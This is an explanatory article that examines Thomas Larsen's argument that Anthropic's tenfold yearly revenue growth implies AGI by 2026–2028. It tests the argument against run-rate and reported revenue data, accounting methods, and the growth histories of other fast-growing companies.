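# AI company revenue growth as an argument for short AGI timelines

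## What is the revenue argument for short AGI timelines?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and people with short timelines think it will likely arrive within a few years. Forecasts vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another. By late 2025, the most bullish people at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, were talking about 2027 and 2028.

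AGI has no precedent, so forecasters often use a proxy. They take a quantity that they can measure now and that has risen steadily, guess the level it will have reached when AGI exists, and extend the trend to that level. The revenue argument does this with the sales of AI companies. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, stated it briefly in a 2026 forum post. His version uses the sales of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and gives a date for AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

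### Run rates and world GDP

Nearly all the revenue figures in this debate are run rates, which are recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Companies typically multiply their latest month's revenue by 12, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains. A company that earned $1 billion in March has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in January.

For a business growing at an ordinary pace, the run rate is close to annual revenue. But if a company growing steadily at tenfold a year had a run rate of $100 billion in December, it would have earned only roughly $43 billion during the year. Using revenue earned over a full year instead of run rate would make each date in the argument four or five months later.

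The upper benchmark for revenue is world GDP, the value of all the final goods and services that the world produces in a year, roughly $120 trillion in 2026. Unlike revenue, GDP counts only value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $60 of it to a cloud provider. The two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but their combined value added is at most $100. So a company whose revenue equals a tenth of world GDP may produce less than a tenth of it.

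### Larsen's two premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and it may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. Therefore AGI arrives between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

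The historical half of the first premise matches Anthropic's account. In February 2026 the company put its run rate at $14 billion and said, in a statement Willison quotes, that the figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (Axios, 2026) reports that the run rate at the end of 2025 was nearer $9 billion than $10 billion, but a run rate growing tenfold a year would go from $9 billion to $10 billion in about two weeks.

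Larsen gives brief reasons for the floor and ceiling in the second premise. Larsen sets the floor on the grounds that AGI within 2026 seems unlikely. The ceiling is about a tenth of world GDP, because if one company earned that much, the AI industry would probably be so large that AGI must already exist. Since Larsen chose the floor to fit a prior judgement about 2026, it provides no independent evidence against AGI arriving that year.

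The arithmetic is that of compound growth. If revenue today is R and multiplies by g each year, then after t years it is R × gᵗ. Setting that equal to the threshold revenue and solving for t gives

years = log(threshold revenue / current revenue) / log(yearly growth factor).

Any base of logarithm works, but base ten is convenient because the numerator is then the number of factors of ten by which revenue must still grow, and the denominator is the number of factors of ten by which it grows each year. With Larsen's figures, the floor is log(100/10) / log(10) = 1/1, or one year from the end of 2025. The ceiling is log(10,000/10) / log(10) = 3/1, or three years. A threshold of $1 trillion, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, would be reached at the end of 2027.

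The highest threshold is a hundred times the lowest, yet the range translates into a window of only two years. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, since a forecaster can be very unsure about the right threshold and still get a narrow answer. That precision depends entirely on the growth rate in the first premise, which is the premise Larsen trusts less. If revenue only doubled every year, the same range of thresholds would cover more than six and a half years, from the spring of 2029 to the end of 2035.

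### Which premise carries the weight

Larsen expects revenue growth to slow but doesn't know when, and can imagine it continuing until AGI. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that the same trend would require $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and sees no deep reason why it has to continue. Patel calls this ultimately a question about AI capabilities. Patel is surely right, and this makes the first premise an odd input to the argument, because anyone who doubts that capabilities will improve fast enough will also doubt the revenue. Some critics go further and call the whole inference circular.

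Larsen is more confident about the revenue threshold for AGI than about the thresholds used in almost any other forecasting method. One alternative is to estimate how much computation it would take to match or to train something like a human brain, and then predict when developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used this method and got a median of 2050 for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Another is to extend the trend in scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Larsen objects that it is very hard to say which amount of computation, or which score, corresponds to AGI. Revenue tracks AI's effect on the world much more directly, because customers pay for work that is worth something to them, and a high test score may not translate into such work.

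The AI Futures Project's other forecasts partly support Larsen's argument. The group long relied on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, the group makes almost the same objection to benchmarks as Larsen, conceding that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

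But the group does not draw Larsen's conclusion from it. It gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, partly because the level of uplift that would mark full automation is clearer than the level of revenue that would. In December 2025 it had already cited uncertainty about the revenue threshold as a reason to extrapolate capabilities instead. The group is therefore noticeably less convinced than Larsen, who works there, of the premise Larsen likes best. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Larsen compares revenue with computing power and benchmark scores and does not mention uplift. The targets also differ slightly, since the group is forecasting automated coding and Larsen is forecasting AGI.

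Larsen defines AGI with a thought experiment about AI research and development. AGI exists once removing the AIs would slow that work more than removing the humans would. This differs slightly from the usual definition because it tests only one industry. An AI could pass and still be a poor lawyer or teacher, and so fall short of doing most of the cognitive work humans do. Larsen thinks the choice of definition hardly matters, because the argument should work under any reasonable one.

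That is partly right, given how wide the threshold range is. If a stricter definition required three times as much revenue, the date would move by less than six months at tenfold annual growth, but by a full year at threefold growth. The argument's tolerance for different definitions therefore also depends on the first premise.

### A whole industry instead of one company

In December 2025, before Larsen's calculation, the AI Futures Project published a coarser one for the frontier AI companies combined. It extrapolated their revenue, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to the point where AI revenue would make up most of world GDP. The formula gives log(100,000/20) / log(4.1) = 3.70/0.61, or about six years, which puts revenue of $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group called the exercise a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off,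 but gave it some weight because AI could in principle do everything.

That is three years later than the end of Larsen's range. The lower growth rate accounts for more of the difference than the starting revenue and the higher threshold ($100 trillion against $10 trillion) combined. With Larsen's tenfold growth but the industry's starting revenue and $100 trillion threshold, the date is September 2029, about eight months after the end of Larsen's range. With Larsen's starting revenue and $10 trillion threshold but 4.1-fold growth, the date is November 2030, nearly two years after the end of that range. The starting revenue has little effect, since the industry date would be only three to four months earlier if the frontier companies had been earning $30 billion at the end of 2025 instead of $20 billion.

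In August 2026, Josh You and Lynette Bye repeated the industry calculation with newer numbers in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had reached a combined run rate of $105 billion. If that tripled each year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years, in 2032. The date is much the same as before because the higher starting revenue and more cautious growth rate roughly cancel out. You and Bye say this is not a reasonable forecast. They use it to show that either growth slows within those six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

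### How far the date moves

The choice of company matters about as much as the choice between one company's revenue and the whole industry's. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI companies' revenue, fitted exponential trends to the revenue of the two leading companies, starting when each first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. It found that revenue grew about 10x a year at Anthropic (90% confidence interval 8x to 12x) and 3.4x a year at OpenAI (3.3x to 3.6x).

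The statistical noise in Anthropic's trend shifts the projection by only about six months. The company's run rate would reach $10 trillion in October 2028 if it grew 12x a year, and in April 2029 if it grew 8x a year. Using OpenAI's trend instead delays the date by about two years. OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $21 billion, more than twice Anthropic's, but on its own trend it would pass $100 billion in the spring of 2027 and $10 trillion at the start of 2031.

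Larsen's argument has a small gap because the first premise is about Anthropic and the second is about the leading AI company, which by revenue was OpenAI at the end of 2025. The premises connect only if Anthropic takes the lead and keeps it. Anthropic took the lead in April 2026, when its run rate passed $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for OpenAI, according to Axios.

If both trends continued, Anthropic would be earning $10 trillion and OpenAI about $800 billion at the end of 2028, giving Anthropic more than nine-tenths of their combined revenue. But in justifying the ceiling, Larsen assumes that the leading company has only a tenth to a fifth of the AI industry's revenue. Chipmakers, cloud providers and firms that build products on the models could earn the rest, but then much of the industry total would be the same money counted several times.

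The more likely departure from Larsen's figures is that Anthropic itself grows more slowly. Epoch AI found weak evidence of a break in the trend in July 2025, after which revenue grew 7x a year. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project expects the tenfold growth to slow soon and gives a median estimate of 5x to 7x for the current rate. The table applies the formula to these rates and two others, starting from $10 billion at the end of 2025.

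| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | Larsen; Epoch AI's fit for Anthropic | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 7x | Epoch AI's fit for Anthropic after July 2025 | March 2027 | May 2028 | July 2029 |
| 5x | Low end of the range in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* | June 2027 | November 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3.4x | Epoch AI's fit for OpenAI | November 2027 | October 2029 | August 2031 |
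| 2x | Illustration | April 2029 | August 2032 | December 2035 |

The dates in the $100 billion column span a little more than two years, while those in the $10 trillion column span seven. Being wrong about growth therefore matters more for someone who thinks AGI will come only when AI earns a good part of world GDP than for someone who thinks it will come with modest revenue.

Anthropic's revenue has already exceeded the near-term projections in the slower rows. You and Bye note that its run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, whereas steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have put it at about $38 billion. Restarting the calculation from $65 billion moves the $10 trillion date about three months earlier, to October 2028, if revenue grows 10x a year, and about seven months earlier, to September 2029, if it grows 5x a year.

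All of these dates assume a constant growth rate, so the table doesn't show how a slowdown would affect them. You and Bye describe the slowdown that the history of other technology companies would suggest, from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50% growth, then to the 20% or 30% of a mature giant. If Anthropic ends 2026 at $100 billion, the bottom of the range that Dwarkesh thinks likely, and then follows those steps one year at a time, settling at 25% growth from 2030, its revenue passes $1 trillion in the middle of 2030 and $10 trillion late in 2040. The first figure, the bottom of Larsen's range, is reached on schedule, but the second, the top of his range, is reached almost twelve years late.

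## How fast has AI company revenue grown?

Until October 2026, outsiders could check Larsen's first premise only against Anthropic's announcements and leaks to the press. On October 26 the company published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), and a week later it added third-quarter accounts. These documents confirm that revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, and even faster in the first half of 2026. They also show that growth slowed sharply in the third quarter.

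### The figures since 2023

Reported revenue is what a company recognizes over a completed quarter or year under standard US accounting rules (GAAP). Anthropic's reported revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (*Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), so it grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the amended prospectus for revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. The first-half total implies $4.73 billion for the first quarter.

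OpenAI started out larger than Anthropic and has grown more slowly. Its revenue grew by a factor of 3.5, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*), then grew 18% in the second quarter and about 50% in the third, to $10 billion (Business Today, *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*). OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come mostly from leaked investor documents and are a little less trustworthy than Anthropic's.

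Run rates are available for more dates. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid 'Exponential Growth in Demand'*) and about $9 billion at the end of that year. It reached $47 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the latest figure, $81 billion on October 31, in a second amendment to its prospectus (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

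The table gives these figures in billions of dollars. The reported columns show revenue for the year or quarter named in brackets.

| Date | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI run rate | Combined run rate | Anthropic reported | OpenAI reported | Combined reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | – | – | 2.1 | 0.04 (2023) | – | – |
| End of 2024 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.39 (2024) | 3.7 (2024) | 4.1 |
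| End of 2025 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 4.59 (2025) | 13.07 (2025) | 17.7 |
| Early April 2026 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 4.73 (Q1) | 5.7 (Q1) | 10.4 |
| May 2026 | 47 | 30 | 77 | – | – | – |
| End of June 2026 | – | – | – | 11.56 (Q2) | 6.7 (Q2) | 18.3 |
| Early August 2026 | 65 | 40 | 105 | – | – | – |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | 50 | 121 | 16.96 (Q3) | 10.0 (Q3) | 27.0 |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | 50 | 131 | – | – | – |
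| End of November 2026 | – | 50 | – | – | – | – |

Three of the entries are estimates. OpenAI's run rate for the end of 2024 is the combined figure minus Anthropic's. Its October figure is the value given for both September and November, assuming no change in between. Anthropic's September figure is Ehsan's calculation.

### Why the run rate is higher than reported revenue

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying what customers paid for usage over the last 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and adding one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. For example, if customers had paid $5.2 billion for usage in the four weeks to October 31 and were paying $1.1 billion a month in subscriptions, the run rate would be 5.2 × 13 + 1.1 × 12, or about $81 billion. That split is invented, but it is close to the proportions of 2025, when usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions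 $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Anthropic could end 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion after bringing in $4.59 billion in revenue that year, because the run rate leaves out the early months, when revenue was lower. If sales stopped growing, the run rate and annual revenue would converge within a year.

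The accounts show that the leaked run rates forecasters had been using were about right. A quarter's revenue multiplied by four should be close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter. For the second quarter of 2026 this gives $46.2 billion, and the leaked run rate for May was $47 billion. For the third quarter it gives $67.8 billion, which falls between the leaked run rates of $65 billion in late July and $71 billion in late September.

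Run rates are still a fragile measure, because one busy month raises the whole figure. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from usage, which customers can cut at any time. Anthropic cautions in its prospectus, as Ehsan notes, that nobody has independently verified the run rate and that holidays can make it swing.

The run rate can also include money from customers Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Anthropic estimates that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They probably include rival AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Losing all of them would make little difference to the argument, because even if revenue only doubled each year, a 7% cut would delay any given threshold by less than six weeks.

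### Why the two companies count cloud sales differently

Many customers buy Claude or GPT models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Anthropic uses gross accounting for these sales. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for some partner sales, recording only its own share. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, puts that share at 20 cents on the dollar.

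Both methods comply with GAAP. Which one a company should use depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, according to an accounting professor cited in Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Anthropic considers itself the primary provider wherever a customer buys Claude. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

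Gross accounting raises Anthropic's reported revenue but has little effect on its growth. In 2025 about 47% of its sales came through cloud platforms, which kept about $351 million, or 8% of the company's total revenue. In the first half of 2026 the platforms' share of sales was almost the same, at 48%. But fees to sales partners, including the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That increase alone equals about 17% of revenue for the half-year.

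If Anthropic had subtracted all partner fees from its sales, its reported revenue would have grown about thirteenfold instead of fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A 17% lower run rate would delay reaching $10 trillion by about a month if revenue grew tenfold each year, and by about three months if it doubled each year.

The accounting matters much more for judging which company is ahead. Mills reports that OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion becomes about $70 billion under Anthropic's method. The higher number circulated in the press in September. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of that month, so the two companies were practically level when measured the same way, although the published figures gave Anthropic a lead of more than 40%.

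The accounting method also affects the date on which Anthropic took the lead. On the published figures, Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026 and led by about $5 billion, four months earlier than Epoch AI had projected from the two companies' trends. But Albergotti reported that gross accounting would have added up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, which would have kept it ahead. By May, Anthropic was at $47 billion and OpenAI at about $30 billion, a gap too large for that adjustment to close.

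### Did Anthropic grow tenfold in 2026?

Anthropic's reported revenue for the year will almost certainly reach ten times its 2025 total, or $45.9 billion. The company had already earned $33.2 billion by the end of September, so it needs $12.7 billion in the fourth quarter, which is three-quarters of what it earned in the third.

It is less clear whether the run rate, which Larsen uses, will grow tenfold in 2026. With two months of the year left, it was $81 billion, nine times its level at the end of 2025. To reach ten times that level, or $90 billion, it would have to grow 11% in those two months. To reach $100 billion, which is ten times Larsen's rounded starting figure, it would have to grow 23%.

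The run rate grew about 14% in October, and two more months at that pace would bring it to $105 billion. It grew only about 9% over August and September combined, and a repeat of that would bring it to about $88 billion, just short of both targets. The premise therefore seems likely to hold for 2026, and if it doesn't, the run rate should fall only slightly short.

Some people who had bet on failure nearly gave up hope during the year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Charles, who had considered the bet "dead money" but gave himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning after the third-quarter slowdown. Anthropic then disclosed its growth in October, which should have lowered his odds again.

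But the growth was very uneven. Revenue has to rise 78% each quarter to grow tenfold in a year at a steady pace. Anthropic's reported revenue rose far more than that in the first half of 2026 and far less in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The table shows how much revenue would grow in a year if each quarter's growth rate continued.

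| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Same growth for four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | 4.8x |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% | nearly 30x |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36x |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6x |

The last entry annualizes the growth from the second quarter to the third, when revenue rose by a factor of 1.467. Four quarters of the same growth would multiply revenue by 1.467⁴, or about 4.6.

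The slow growth in the bottom row is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. Growth was just as slow at the end of 2025 (top row), and the next two quarters were the fastest in the table. Extrapolating the 48% would have given about $4.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, well under half of what Anthropic earned.

Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. This was the first quarter in which it added fewer dollars than in the quarter before, as Collins (2026) observes in *Anthropic, First Read*. In the earlier slow quarter, in late 2025, growth slowed only in percentage terms.

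Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Adding that back raises the growth rate from 47% to 52%, so most of the slowdown must have come from usage and subscriptions.

It is less clear why those slowed. Mowshowitz blames a period when rivals' models compared well with Claude. Writing in late October, he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter with the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility, more worrying for the company, that demand for its products, including the coding agent Claude Code, is close to saturation.

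Revenue grew 14% in October, which favours Mowshowitz's explanation. At that monthly rate, revenue would be nearly five times higher after a year. But one month is weak evidence, especially since summer holidays may have depressed usage in August.

The 47% figure may also understate the slowdown. Quarterly revenue is an average over three months, so growth from the second quarter to the third mostly reflects what happened between mid-May and mid-August. The run rate, which is more up to date, rose 25% in the three months to the end of October, from $65 billion to $81 billion. Even with the strong October included, that compounds to only 2.4-fold growth in a year.

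Measured growth rates can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's revenue rose about 50% in the third quarter, a pace that would multiply it fivefold in a year, but its run rate did not grow in October or November. People familiar with the matter, quoted by the Hindustan Times, attribute this largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

### When would Anthropic reach $10 trillion?

The run rate on October 31 was $81 billion, so revenue has to grow by a factor of about 123 to reach the top of Larsen's range. The time this takes is again a ratio of logarithms, log(10,000/81) / log(g). The numerator is 2.09. At tenfold growth the denominator is 1, so it takes 2.09 years, until early December 2028. At 4.6-fold growth the denominator is 0.66, so it takes a little under 3.2 years, until the end of December 2029.

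| Yearly growth | What it corresponds to | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | Larsen's first premise | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 4.6x | Anthropic's third-quarter growth, compounded | December 2026 | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 3x | Roughly the two companies' combined growth in 2024 | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 2.4x | Anthropic's run rate from August to October 2026, compounded | January 2027 | September 2029 | April 2032 |
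| 2x | Illustration | February 2027 | June 2030 | October 2033 |

The first row is almost the same as Larsen's original projection. After ten months of very uneven growth, Anthropic was still on the line that leads to $10 trillion at the end of 2028, but it was no longer growing fast enough to stay on it. At its third-quarter pace, it would reach $10 trillion a year later, and at the pace of the latest three months, more than three years later.

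Anthropic reaches $100 billion in revenue, the bottom of Larsen's range, by February 2027 at every growth rate in the table, so only a stall or a fall in sales would delay it by much. Whether AGI could plausibly exist at that level of revenue now depends entirely on the second premise.

None of these rates is likely to stay constant for years. Quarterly growth has ranged from 47% to 144% within a single year, so the choice of quarter to extrapolate from can move the projected $10 trillion date by years. An average over a longer period is safer. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier, but that comparison includes the two exceptional quarters in the first half of 2026, and the multiple will fall if growth stays near its recent pace.

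### Why one company may grow faster than its industry

Anthropic's revenue has grown both because the AI market has grown and because Anthropic's share of it has grown. A company that is overtaking a rival can grow much faster than the market, because it takes some sales the rival would otherwise have made. This matters to Larsen's argument because the market can keep growing as long as customers find more uses for AI, but Anthropic's share can't exceed 100%.

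You and Bye therefore look at Anthropic and OpenAI together. The two companies' combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, and 4.7-fold in 2025, to $30 billion. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion, a pace of 7.5-fold a year. Anthropic taking OpenAI's customers does not fully explain the acceleration in 2026, because the combined total also grew faster.

You and Bye suspect that coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of spending, and they compare this with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, and its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024.

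Growth in the combined series had begun to slow even before August. You and Bye note that the total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but took around four months to double again. They warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain for a precise calculation.

Later figures show the same trend. At the end of October, Anthropic was at $81 billion and OpenAI at $50 billion, for a total of about $131 billion, a quarter more than the August figure. At that pace, revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, slower than in any year of the series. But the period is short, and part of the slowdown is due to OpenAI's stall.

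Part of Anthropic's growth came from its rising share of the combined run rate, which went from about 15% at the end of 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. The combined run rate grew 4.7-fold that year and Anthropic's share doubled, so its own run rate grew ninefold. In the first ten months of 2026, the combined run rate grew 4.4-fold and Anthropic's share doubled again to 62%, so its run rate again grew ninefold.

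This can't happen a third time, because even if Anthropic took all of OpenAI's sales, its share would rise only from 62% to 100%, a factor of 1.6. The wider market offers somewhat more room. You and Bye cite an estimate from the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. Anthropic had roughly a third of that, so capturing every other company's sales would about triple its revenue, after which it could grow only as fast as the industry.

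Extrapolating Anthropic's trend alone therefore means assuming that Anthropic will have more than 90% of its and OpenAI's combined revenue by the end of 2028. Its share was 62% in October 2026, and would be lower if both companies used the same accounting method.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was not growing steadily either. Its reported revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters, and OpenAI regained momentum in the third with new models and aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The gap may have widened again in October and November, when OpenAI's revenue was flat. But if new models and price cuts can move customers that quickly, it would be hard for one company to reach a nine-tenths share and even harder to keep it.

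A more cautious assumption is that Anthropic keeps its current share of combined revenue, so its revenue grows at the same rate as the total. If that rate returned to its 2025 level of 4.7-fold a year, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in December 2029, a year after the end of Larsen's range. At the 2024 rate of 3.1-fold a year, it would reach $10 trillion in February 2031.

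## How long do fast-growing companies keep growing?

Anthropic's growth slowed in the second half of 2026, but a few months of accounts are not enough to tell whether this will last. Company history covers a much longer period and provides a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. No known company has come close to the growth that Larsen's first premise requires through 2028, although Anthropic has already broken several records.

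### From $1 billion to $100 billion

In Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025), Greg Burnham found four US companies in the past fifty years that had gone from less than $1 billion of yearly revenue to more than $10 billion within three years. He left out companies that grew mainly by buying others.

| Company | Years | Source of the growth | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
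| Google | 2002–2005 | Search advertising | Took ten years to go from $10 billion to $100 billion |
| Uber | 2014–2017 | Ride-hailing | About $44 billion in 2024 |
| Cheniere Energy | 2015–2018 | US natural gas boom | Doubled to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices spiked, then fell back |
| Moderna | 2020–2021 | Covid-19 vaccine | Fell to about $3 billion by 2024 |

The thresholds appear to be in 2024 dollars. Google had about $6 billion in revenue in 2005, according to Axios, so it qualifies only after adjusting for inflation.

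Google is the only one of the four that later reached $100 billion. Much of Moderna's growth came from the pandemic and much of Cheniere's came from gas prices, and their revenue fell when demand or prices fell.

Epoch AI also looked at how long companies take to grow from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue, because OpenAI was projecting $100 billion in 2028, three years after earning $13 billion. It found no company that had grown so much in three years. Seven US companies had done it within ten years, with median growth of about 30% a year. Tesla and Meta were the fastest of these, at seven years. The fastest company outside the US was ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, which took five years, from 2019 to 2024.

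Epoch AI found only three companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere did it in 2022 because gas prices spiked. Both companies' revenue levelled off and declined over the next two years. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, more than doubled its revenue two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion.

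At any of these rates, Anthropic would take years to reach $10 trillion in annual revenue. From its run rate of $81 billion in October 2026, it would get there in 2045 if it grew 30% a year, in 2037 at ByteDance's pace, and in 2033 if it doubled every year as Nvidia did.

The search may have missed some cases, because Burnham had no full database of company revenue and relied on three AI chatbots, with manual spot checks. But in April 2026 Axios also looked for a company that had matched Anthropic's growth, in any industry or era, and found none.

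### How 2026 compares

Anthropic's revenue was less than $1 billion in 2024 and more than $10 billion in the first half of 2026. It grew that much in two years, faster than any of the four companies except Moderna.

Anthropic will probably also break ByteDance's record. If its run rate grows by 40% a year from October's level, its revenue will exceed $100 billion in 2027, two years after it was less than $5 billion.

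OpenAI is also ahead of the path Epoch AI called unprecedented, in which revenue grows 2.3-fold in 2026. Its revenue was about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters. At a run rate of $50 billion, it would bring in another $12.5 billion in the fourth, for a total of about $35 billion, 2.7 times its 2025 revenue.

Anyone who relied on company history in late 2025 would have forecast far too little revenue growth for 2026. Epoch AI concluded from that history that OpenAI would probably miss its 2028 revenue target, but noted that OpenAI's revenue was tripling each year and that this growth could slow somewhat and still meet the target.

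The record time for growing from nothing to $100 billion has also been falling. Six of the seven US companies reached $100 billion in the past fifteen years, and FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* estimates that the record time falls by about 40% per decade. That trend helps explain why a recently founded company might beat Google's time, but it is much too gradual to explain Anthropic's growth.

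$100 billion is only the bottom of Larsen's range. Walmart, one of the largest companies in the world by revenue, takes in about $700 billion a year. A company with $10 trillion in annual revenue would be about 14 times as large. No company has ever reached that size, so Larsen has no historical base rate to use for it.

### Growth after a surge

A commenter on Larsen's forum post *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* (2026) offered two closer matches for Anthropic's surge in early 2026, both from the pandemic. Zoom briefly doubled its revenue in a quarter from a run rate above $1 billion, and Moderna's revenue rose about 2.5-fold in one quarter of 2021 from a run rate of $7 billion. Growth at both companies then collapsed.

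Another commenter thought these cases made Anthropic look more impressive, because its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 from a higher base than either company's. The commenter attributed this growth simply to better products, with no pandemic to help. The comparison is right for that quarter, but Moderna grew faster over a full year, with revenue rising from about $800 million in 2020 to more than $18 billion in 2021.

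What happens after a surge in revenue depends partly on its cause. Moderna lost most of its revenue because people stopped needing so many vaccines, whereas companies that have found a use for coding agents are unlikely to stop needing software. Zoom is the more worrying comparison because it kept most of the customers it had gained, yet its revenue hardly grew after 2022, since nearly everyone who wanted video calls already had them. Revenue from coding agents could also level off without falling.

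Nvidia is the best example of a company that kept growing fast at a large size. Its revenue kept doubling each year even after its run rate passed $100 billion, so size alone doesn't prevent revenue from doubling. But Nvidia's growth comes from the same AI boom as Anthropic's, so it isn't independent evidence that such booms last.

### How quickly growth fades

Software investors have a rule of thumb that a company's yearly growth rate falls by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles. By this rule, a company growing 90% a year at $50 million in revenue would be growing 45% to 60% a year at $100 million.

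Exponential View brought the rule into this debate in late 2025 by using it to project OpenAI's revenue. It attributed the rule to data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, and admitted that it had no comparable companies of OpenAI's size.

ICONIQ's published benchmarks support the general pattern, though not those exact fractions. *The ICONIQ Growth Enterprise Five* (Guo, 2023) used data from 96 business software companies. The top quarter usually grew 2- to 2.5-fold a year until they reached $100 million of recurring revenue, but in 2022 and 2023 growth dropped to about 1.5-fold for companies passing $50 million. ICONIQ (2025) described a new class of AI companies growing faster than the companies in the earlier data.

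The revenue a company adds in a year is roughly its current revenue times its growth rate. If the growth rate halves whenever revenue doubles, the company adds the same amount every year, so its revenue rises in a straight line. If the growth rate falls by only a third, the amount added rises by a third with each doubling. Smart Bear's *Exponential growth* finds something similar at the software company HubSpot, which added $17 million, $23 million, $28 million and $34 million in successive years while its growth rate fell from about 60% to 30%.

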